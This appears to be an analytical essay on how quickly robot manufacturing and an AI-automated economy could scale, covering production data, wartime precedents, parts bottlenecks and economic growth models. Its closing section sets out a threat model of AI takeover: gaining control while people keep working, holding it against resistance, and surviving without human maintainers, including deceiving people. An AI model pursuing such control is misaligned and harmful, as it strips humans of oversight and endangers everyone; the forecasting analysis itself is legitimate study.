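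More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data rather than ordinary labour, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 19% went into customer service and guidance, 13% into manufacturing, and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore got only about 4,000 humanoids in six months. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) estimates instead that "industrial and commercial" uses made up over 70%, but that category may include robots that companies rent out for shows.

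Small models dominate entertainment and research, so few of the existing robots could carry bricks even with perfect software. Industrial robots, mostly arms, are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that about 5 million were in use in factories in 2025 and that companies installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow by only about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

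### Growth under wartime conditions

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that people, rather than a superintelligent AI, would run the factories, and they mostly left out how new robots could help build more robots.

Humanoid robot output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. If that continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031, but growth has already slowed a little, falling short of the fourfold increase the trend implied for 2026. Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it started from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection and security and which now cost as little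 as $1,600.

The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. Most of the examples are from wars.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
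| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this range to a scenario in which demand jumps at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years later, output would be 10 to 30 million a year.

The top of that range is hard to believe because output would have to grow more than fivefold every year for three years. That is faster than in any of the six cases, including synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière lower their own estimate once they consider factories and parts.

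### Factories and gearboxes

Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after work started on the site. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is no object, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers would therefore spend much of the first year after a jump in demand building capacity.

By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a tiny workforce for that output, although it excludes suppliers' workers. The estimate also suggests that replacing assembly workers with robots wouldn't speed up the early stages much, because assembly labour would not be the main shortage.

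Precision gearboxes, called reducers, are scarcer. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, and a reducer turns this into the slow, strong movement that a knee or shoulder needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, the type that suits joints such as the hip, each year. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six of them, so current supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry bought any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots could use ten times as many without difficulty.

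Suppliers can expand because reducers don't need clean rooms or the extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière think a jump in demand could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But their calculation assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers, which would make the robots best able to do delicate work the slowest to mass-produce.

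The last column below gives annual output at the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | About 3–8 million at wartime growth rates |
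| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million at wartime growth rates |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The figure for arms is a rough calculation based on Denain and Rivière's suggested doubling time of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot. Arms may matter more than humanoids to an economy that redesigns its factories, and they start from a much larger base. Most of today's wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so their huge numbers are weak evidence of how soon a mine could run without people.

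### Eleven years of doubling

Starting from 50,000 humanoids a year, the time to reach 100 million a year depends on the factor $g$ by which output grows each year:

$$n = \frac{\ln(100{,}000{,}000/50{,}000)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 2{,}000}{\ln g}$$

Doubling every year takes about 11 years and tripling takes about 7.

| Yearly growth factor | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
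| 1.3 | 29 | 38 | Many large companies, over sustained periods |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | Tesla's car production, in many individual years |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | US fighter planes came close during the war |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.3 | US combat aircraft, for a year or so at most |

None of these precedents comes close to 11 consecutive years of doubling, which would multiply output 2,000-fold. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, or 22-fold over three years, and collapsed when the war ended. Young companies can grow even faster for a short time. The robot maker Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, but that is still less than 9,000 a year.

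Growth also depends on demand. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which implies growth of less than 80% a year from the 2026 level. But that forecast is for ordinary markets. If robots could do most manual work, demand would be unlikely to run out before output reached the hundreds of millions, and costs would fall as output grew. If each doubling of output cut the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels, 11 doublings would cut it by more than 90%.

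Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots requires rapid growth, even though it sounds slow beside these figures. A company that made 1,000 of the new robots in its first year would have to double its output every year for about 17 years, or triple it every year for between 10 and 11, to reach 100 million a year. Much of his disagreement with Cotra is about when to start counting. She asked him whether one should extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee granted that manufacturing is quite predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think the humanoids on sale today are good enough to count as the start. If they are, the industry has already completed five or six of the 17 doublings.

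Denain and Rivière's scenario is faster than Lee's. If output reached 5 to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2034 or 2035, about seven years after the jump in demand.

### Converting car plants

During the Second World War, car companies switched to making planes and tanks. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated what the car industry could do if it switched to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If the same plants could produce half that weight in robots of 80 kilograms each, they would make

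$$\frac{90\text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 840\text{ million}$$

robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years. Without converted car plants, he calculates that it would take 17 years of doubling from 10,000 units.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard a machine is to make, because a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot of floor space each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At those rates, converting every car plant in the world would give about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. The 0.09 estimate is uncertain because it relies on Agility Robotics' target of 10,000 robots a year for a factory that recently made 500 at most.

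Factory buildings could be converted quickly. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But converting factories would not increase the supply of parts. Making 80 million humanoids a year would require about 160 times the present supply of planetary reducers, and making a billion would require 2,000 times the present supply. One of Todd's readers argued that material supply is nearly always a factory's bottleneck, and that scaling up would take 20 years because a humanoid resembles a surgical robot more than a car. Twenty years seems too pessimistic given that 1X already sells a humanoid for $20,000, but the objection about suppliers is a good one.

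Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a much faster build-up. He told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy or partner with car factories, and would make mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids. He guesses that superintelligent AI could transform industry about five times faster than people did in the Second World War. He reasons that the best industrialists are much faster than good ones, which suggests that people are far from the maximum possible speed.

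The argument supports expecting some speed-up, but not a fivefold one rather than a twofold one. With a fivefold speed-up, Tesla's Shanghai plant would have produced its first trial cars about seven weeks after work began on an empty site. A superintelligent AI could order equipment earlier, avoid mistakes and build many plants at once, but workers would still have to install and test precision machinery.

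In an online discussion of Todd's estimate, *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo guessed that humanity could raise annual production of humanoids from 10,000 to a billion in about five years without superintelligence, if everyone thought robots were the key to winning a world war. He thought it would take about a year with superintelligence in charge. Todd replied that the first guess requires tenfold growth five years in a row, which the wartime economy did not achieve. By Kokotajlo's reading of the data, production of American combat aircraft grew tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year.

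The wartime comparison is good evidence that output could triple annually for a few years, and converting car plants could plausibly achieve this. That would be enough to shorten Lee's 10 to 20 years if today's robot bodies are good enough. But the comparison is weak evidence for a billion robots within five years, because none of the wartime industries compared had to expand its supply of a critical part 2,000-fold.

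### How long a robot lasts

The number of robots at work depends on their service life as much as on factory output. If factories make $P$ robots a year and each one lasts $L$ years, the number in use settles at

$$S = P \times L$$

Doubling a robot's life therefore raises the long-run number of working robots as much as doubling the number of factories. While output is growing, the share of new robots that replace worn-out ones is $g^{-L}$. The table's second column assumes steady output of 10 million robots a year, and the third assumes that output doubles every year.

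| Service life | Robots in use at steady output | Share of output that replaces old robots during doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 190,000 | 99% |
| 1 year | 10 million | 50% |
| 3 years | 30 million | 13% |
| 10 years | 100 million | 0.1% |

If robot output doubles every year, a service life of one year halves the number of robots in use compared with robots that never wear out, which delays the build-up by only one year. A short service life matters more once growth slows. An economy that needed 100 million of these robots would have to make 100 million every year to maintain that number, whereas robots that lasted ten years would need only a tenth as many factories.

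Industrial robot arms last a long time. The number in use grew by roughly 410,000 in 2025 while companies installed more than 600,000, so about 190,000 left service, or around 4% of the total. Humanoids may not last as long, because they have to carry their own weight and sometimes fall over, while arms are bolted down and repeat planned movements.

Little public evidence exists on how long humanoid robots last under heavy use. Todd assumes three years of continuous work. One critic in the discussion replied that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. Another, who often sees planes full of technicians flying to service factories in Monterrey, Mexico, expects robots to create a lot of repair work for people. Todd replied that repair shops would become common once robots did. Kokotajlo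 accepts that the first useful robots might wear out after a year.

A robot that lasted only a year could still be affordable if it were cheap enough. A $10,000 robot that worked 20 hours a day for a year would cost about $1.40 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it lasted only a week, it would cost about $71 an hour. Lee's robot with the worn-out elbow would need only a new motor, so its real cost would depend on how quickly a person or another robot could replace it on site.

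## Explosive growth when some physical work still needs people

An economy that runs on robots has to replace the ones that wear out before it can grow. Let $Y$ be a year's output, $K$ the value of all the factories, machines and robots, $s$ the share of output that their owners reinvest, and $\delta$ the share of this capital that wears out in a year. The capital then grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{sY}{K} - \delta$$

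and doubles every $0.69/g$ years.

American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to US statistics cited by Forethought. That is 48 cents a year for each dollar of capital. If 7% of the capital wears out each year and owners reinvest a fifth of output, capital grows by 2.6% a year and doubles in 26 years. If they instead reinvest all output, it grows by 41% a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

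Without robots to staff the new factories, manufacturers could not keep this up, because output per dollar of capital would fall.

### Binder's estimate, industry by industry

The one-sector formula treats lathes and office blocks as interchangeable, although one can't be turned into the other. Binder avoids this problem by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

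The first post in his technical series, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, adds robots and computing as two further industries that supply all the labour. Let $x$ be the list of every industry's output. If nobody consumes anything, output has three uses:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $Ax$ is the materials and services that production uses up, $Dx$ is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and $gBx$ is the new equipment and buildings that let every industry grow at the rate $g$. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix contains much more machinery, metal and construction than the American economy does now.

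The results below assume that plants run as intensively as they could in an emergency. Each row adds to the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, with robots and computing paid for | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Mines need twice the capital, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

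Yearly doubling therefore requires owners to reinvest nearly everything. Binder thinks competition would push them in that direction, because after two years a country that reinvested all its output would produce about twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

The price of robots affects Binder's forecast much less than how much human help they need. Even if robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, and plants run only as much as they do now, the economy would still double in just over two years.

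Delays in construction matter more. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a simple version of the calculation. If capital would grow at the rate $a$ with no delay, but starts working only $L$ years after the economy commits the resources, the growth rate is the solution of

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

When $a = 0.8$, the doubling time is about 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a delay of half a year, and 22 months with a delay of two years. If robots could do construction work but often got stuck on muddy sites, growth would slow in this way but not stop.

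The first doubling would take longer than the later ones, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* uses the output of electricity and other utilities to measure the economy's overall size. If half of the economy's output is saved and construction delays average half a year, utility output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Metals and machinery grow much faster, since the economy starts with so little of them. Power supply is already a large industry, and expanding it takes a lot of capital.

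All these figures assume that robots do the work exactly as people did it in 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder lets producers drop the offices that only people need, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which is an advantage if labour is nearly free. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. But the older methods are also riskier, because they need more people if automation is incomplete. If people must still do 5% of the work, a mill that uses 50 workers, counting robots, needs ten times as many people as one that produces the same output with five.

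### Automated factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start with AI-directed human labour and then move to a second stage of fully automated factories. Robots would run the factories and build more robots, and the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

They reach this estimate in two ways. The first starts from the manufacturing figures above, which naively imply a doubling time of about two years. Running factories day and night under very capable AI management could shorten this to about a year. The second is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. However, doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two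 years. Cheap AI engineers and managers would then shorten it to about one year.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the number of robots initially doubled every year, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. These periods add up to six years, so physical limits would have to end the acceleration before then.

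The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both have brains that can direct fairly complicated behaviour. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider days or weeks a reasonable limit for how fast the number of machines could double.

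This last stage is much more speculative than the second. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can multiply quickly, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar also recognise that if one necessary kind of machine or factory got cheaper more slowly than the rest, it could hold back the whole process.

### The ceiling when people are still necessary

Now suppose that people must do a share $f$ of the work behind every unit of output, and that nothing can substitute for them. If people did all the work at the start, and everyone moves to the tasks that machines can't do, output can rise at most to

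$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_0} = \frac{1}{f}$$

before labour runs short. For one task in 20, the limit is 20-fold, which an economy that doubled every year would reach in about 4.3 years. If $f$ were 1%, the limit would be 100-fold and would take 6.6 years to reach. Each tenfold cut in $f$ allows another 3.3 doublings.

Faster robot production doesn't raise this ceiling. If machines doubled every week, they would use up a 20-fold allowance in a month.

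Once an economy has reached the ceiling, its output can double only as often as $f$ halves, and growth stops only if $f$ stops falling. Lee's recollection of Waymo's progress implied that its failure rate halved about every 18 months. If the human share of physical work fell at that pace, output could keep doubling every 18 months, growing about 59% a year. If the share halved every five years, output would grow about 15% a year, still far faster than the world economy grows now.

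Binder expects people to have automated the remaining tasks by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold. The slow first doubling makes this more plausible, because 20-fold growth would take much longer than the 4.3 years it would take if output doubled every year. In his model, utilities output takes 6.6 years to quadruple if half of output is saved. If later doublings took one to two years each, it would reach 20 times its starting level after nine to eleven years. Advanced AI could do a great deal of robotics research in that time.

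The human share, $f$, depends heavily on reliability. In the earlier example, where each failed one-minute task took a person five minutes to fix, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% cut the human share from 5% to 0.5%, which would raise the ceiling from 20-fold to 200-fold. But if people also had to do routine servicing that amounted to 1% of the work, the ceiling at 99.9% reliability would be only 67-fold, and even robots that never failed could not raise it above 100-fold.

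An average across the economy may not show where people are still needed. Suppose a quarter of all work takes place on building sites and in other unprepared places, where people still do 20% of it, and the rest takes place in factories, where they do 0.5%. People then do 5.4% of all work, and output can rise about 19-fold. Fully automating the factories would raise this only to 20-fold, whereas halving the human share in the unprepared places would raise it to 35-fold.

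Construction is probably the most important case for the growth forecast. Buildings and other structures make up about 49% of the value of the capital in Binder's tables, so a self-expanding economy would have to produce a lot of them. But robots on building sites still mostly handle single steps.

### Whether freed workers can fill the gap

The 20-fold figure depends on people changing jobs. If machines can't do 5% of all work, about 5% of workers do that work today. For output to rise 20-fold, the other 95% would have to move into it. If they all kept their current jobs or became unemployed, output in a fixed-recipe economy could not rise at all, however many robots it had.

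Suppose the remaining 5% is electrical work, and that training can double the number of electricians every two years. Output can then double only every two years, and reaching the 20-fold limit takes 8.6 years. AI guidance could shorten the training. But if the remaining work involved several trades, output could grow only as fast as the slowest-growing trade, because a building without wiring is unusable even if its plumbing is finished.

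Needing someone on site also raises the human share. Machines at a remote mine might do nearly all of what would otherwise be the work of 100 people, leaving human tasks that add up to one person's work. That looks like a human share of 1%. But if something can go wrong at any hour, someone has to be there all the time, which takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. The human share is then 4.2%, and the ceiling falls from 100-fold to 24-fold. Remote operators could serve many mines at once, but they can't replace a broken hydraulic hose unless a robot on site can do it under their control.

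Binder's claim about freed workers is therefore a good answer to the objection that a few missing tasks would stop growth immediately. It is weaker as an estimate of how far growth would go, because it depends on people such as laid-off accountants in London becoming mechanics in the Atacama Desert. Freed workers might allow the economy to grow fivefold or tenfold rather than 20-fold, although even fivefold growth within a decade would be unprecedented for a large economy.

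### Weak links

Economists usually treat these remaining tasks as "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Tasks that improve slowly come to dominate costs. Suppose machine tasks make up 95% of a product's cost and human tasks make up the other 5%, and the product always needs both in the same proportions. If the machine tasks become ten times cheaper, the human tasks rise to 34% of the cost. If they become 100 times cheaper, the human share rises to 84%, and further cuts in the cost of machine tasks hardly affect the price.

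Computers have improved enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to them has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Computing power became so cheap that firms spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more.

How much weak links limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At $\sigma = 0$ the recipe is fixed, like a car that needs exactly four wheels. At $\sigma = 1$ or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. If machines do everything except a share $f$ of the work, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

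$$m\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $m$ is the factor by which people increase the amount of the remaining work that they do. If everyone moves to that work, $m$ is $1/f$, and the whole expression becomes $(1/f)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same bound for research carried out by people and AI together. The table gives the maximum increase in output when $f$ is 5%.

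| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody changes jobs | Everyone moves to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Binder's 20-fold limit is therefore the most pessimistic entry in its column, although it rests on the optimistic assumption that everyone moves into physical work. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI performed a third of the economy's work, roughly all its cognitive labour, with infinite productivity. Their calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it excludes any gain from office workers taking up physical jobs.

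The estimates of $\sigma$ come from periods when wages and machine prices changed gradually, so they may be a poor guide to what firms would do if robot labour became almost free and electricians became extremely expensive. Firms would then have strong reasons to design buildings that need no electrician, which would lower $f$ as well as raise $\sigma$. Binder gives a similar warning about his own use of such estimates.

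Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes then become infinite before 2060, which in practice means the model breaks down. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth accelerates.

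In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to mostly involve energy rather than human labour, and considers tasks such as caring for people with dementia irrelevant to the expansion of an industrial empire like Elon Musk's.

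Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that people may keep doing for decades: helping a confused patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Robot factories could multiply without kindergartens or professional sport. Only the rewiring is clearly physical work that industry needs, and new factories could avoid much of it through better design.

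The disagreement is also partly about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, while Binder forecasts physical output and deliberately doesn't convert it to GDP. If goods became nearly free while teaching still took as much human time as before, families would spend most of their money on services like teaching. The number of factories, which a military rival would care about more than GDP, could then double every year while GDP grew modestly.

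Even so, Binder's calculation can't show that machines will be able to do all the industrial work. In part 1 of his series, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He grants that they may be right, but says their prediction is about technology rather than economics. An introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objects that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

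### If physical work stays hard for much longer

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has modelled an economy in which AI eventually does all the work that is essential for growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes instead that physical tasks take far more computing than cognitive ones and that some may be impossible to automate. It also limits the supply of workers with each type of skill.

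In one version, cognitive and physical work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and machines can never do the physical part. Output still grows without limit, because more cognitive work can always make up for a shortage of physical work. But it grows more slowly, and physical workers keep a fixed share of income. If each kind of work accounts for half the economy and the amount of physical work stays constant, doubling cognitive work every year doubles output every two years.

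An elasticity of 1 seems too high for mines and building sites. Better planning can reduce wasted concrete, but it can't replace the physical work of pouring a foundation. With a lower elasticity, the same permanent gap in automation would put a ceiling on output.

In Bara's numerical example, cognitive work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 80-year gap comes from two rough assumptions: that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing supply grows by 22% a year. If supply doubled every year, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. The first assumption also looks too high. It implies that controlling a body takes nearly 300 times as much computing as the central estimate Binder uses for a whole human brain, which does much more than control a body. The example shows how a long gap could arise,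 but it is very weak evidence that one will.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt, so a sudden advance in AI need not change the economy suddenly. Electric motors took about 40 years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners first had to redesign their plants around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

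Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A firm can hire a welder without reorganising itself first. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Binder thinks slow adoption could at worst delay the explosion.

The comparison with skilled labourers works best for robots that can take over a human job as it stands. It works much less well for robots that need a redesigned factory, which are the ones most likely to be reliable early on. Electrification is a fair comparison for those robots, because an owner with a working plant may reasonably wait years before tearing it down.

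But the growth forecast doesn't require every owner to adopt robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* includes a simple model in which investors put a constant share $i$ of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at the rate $g$ on its own, and producing as much as the existing economy takes $k$ years' worth of national output in capital, total output doubles after

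$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gk}{i}\right)$$

The time until the economy doubles depends on the logarithm of the amount invested, so the amount has only a small effect. Binder calculates that the economy doubles in about five years if investors contribute 13% of output, and in about twelve if they contribute only 0.1%. Even if hospitals, town councils and most existing factories ignored robots entirely, the doubling would come only about seven years later.

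This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, provided that the separate sector is fully automated. If it still needs outside electricians, miners and repair crews, it has to compete for them with the rest of the economy, and it can't grow faster than it can recruit them. Slow diffusion is then a bigger problem, because firms that don't adopt robots don't release workers. If people still had to do one task in 20 and nobody left their current job, the automated sector would run short of labour almost at once. It could attract workers by paying more, but Binder relies on a supply of labour that comes partly from the widespread adoption his reply treats as unnecessary.

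Other economists expect small gains from AI for reasons beyond adoption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, because tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success are hard for AI to learn. Binder objects that such an estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities. Models have improved enough since then to make the objection convincing for office work, but Acemoglu's description of hard-to-learn tasks still fits repairs in a crawl space fairly well.

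### Energy, materials and regulation

Even an economy of perfectly dexterous robots would face limits that have little to do with unstructured environments. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Limit | Likely effect on growth | Would robots that could work anywhere remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Makes the first doubling take about four years | Partly: they could build power plants day and night |
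| Metals | Slows growth slightly | Partly: they could work poorer and more remote deposits |
| Oil | Runs short once the economy has grown severalfold | No, but the economy could switch to electricity |
| Computer chips | Disputed | Hardly, since chip plants are already highly controlled places |
| Regulation | Delays or prevents growth in some countries | Indirectly, through a better safety record |
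| Human work in unprepared places | Sets the $1/f$ ceiling | Yes |

Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. This would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper would become a more serious problem once the economy was about ten times its current size, when miners would be approaching ores from which the metal is extremely hard to extract, but manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth more. At today's costs, it would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

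Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* questioned whether chip production could double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long construction times by starting more plants at once. One reader doubted that any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry so fast. Another suggested that simpler chips would be easy to scale up but the most advanced ones would not. If chips were the limit, the bottleneck would be precision manufacturing and know-how, which better robots for kitchens and building sites would not relieve.

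Demand could also limit growth, since people may not want twice as many goods every year. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for at least three doublings. After that, much of the growth might have to come from governments competing for military power.

Regulation is harder to forecast because it depends on what governments choose to do. Binder argues that a ban would have to cover almost every country, since automated industry could grow nearly anywhere and would make the countries that hosted it rich. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth permanently, but it doesn't show how long governments could delay it.

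Governments can also create a human share where the technology doesn't need one. If a law required one human supervisor for every 20 robots on a building site, and each robot did one person's work, the human share there would be about 5% even if the robots never failed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the cost of human checking, rather than the cost of automation, is the bottleneck to growth.

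## What physical capability an AI takeover would need

A shortage of electricians, or a law requiring human supervisors, would cap the growth of an automated economy. Neither would necessarily stop an AI from taking control of that economy, because a takeover doesn't require output to multiply, and the electricians and supervisors could keep working under the AI's control.

### Control, resistance and survival

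An AI might gain control while people carried on with their jobs. It might also have to hold that control against people trying to take it back, or keep operating after everyone had died. The table shows which of the six premises behind the forecasts each outcome depends on.

| Outcome | What machines must do | Premises it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining control while people keep working | Almost nothing new | Human-level cognition, plus people who go along with it |
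| Holding control against resistance | Keep power plants and data centres running if their staff walk out | Human-level cognition, plus either loyal workers or many capable robots |
| Surviving without people | Everything, from mining to mending robots | All six, with no human work left over, though manufacturing can be slow |

Surviving without people is harder than explosive growth in one respect and easier in another. An economy can grow up to 20-fold while people still do one task in 20, but an AI with no people left can't leave a single essential task undone for longer than its spare parts last. On the other hand, it can take its time. Let $R$ be the average number of working successors that each robot produces during its life, counting its share of the work on the mines, chips and power supply that robots depend on. If each robot lasts $L$ years and $R$ is above 1, the number of robots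 doubles about every

$$T = L\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln R}$$

years. With a life of three years and an $R$ of 1.1, that is about 22 years. This is useless for an industrial explosion but good enough for survival.

The American research organisation RAND also treats an AI's survival as a separate requirement. According to The Sociable, RAND researchers concluded that an AI could pose a real threat of human extinction only if it had that objective and could connect to key physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and operate without human maintainers. An AI that aimed for control and kept its human maintainers would not need the last of these.

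### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because she found it unproductive to argue over whether artificial general intelligence already exists. In a later post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she divided the path to full automation into three milestones, each defined by what would happen if all the people in a sector suddenly stopped working.

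| Milestone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but the machines still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without the machines |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Without tractors and other machinery, harvests would probably fall by more than 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because nobody would operate the machinery. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because most of the harvest depends on people and machines working together. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner cannot improve on the computer's moves.

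Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning the making of chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems need to exist. She wouldn't be very surprised if AI research had already reached adequacy, and expects it to do so within a couple of years. She thinks parity could take another couple of years and supremacy one more. The resulting AI would probably learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need, so she expects automating AI production to mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

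This last step assumes that robots mainly lack intelligence. If they also need better hands and longer-lasting motors, AI research supremacy could come years before AI production adequacy.

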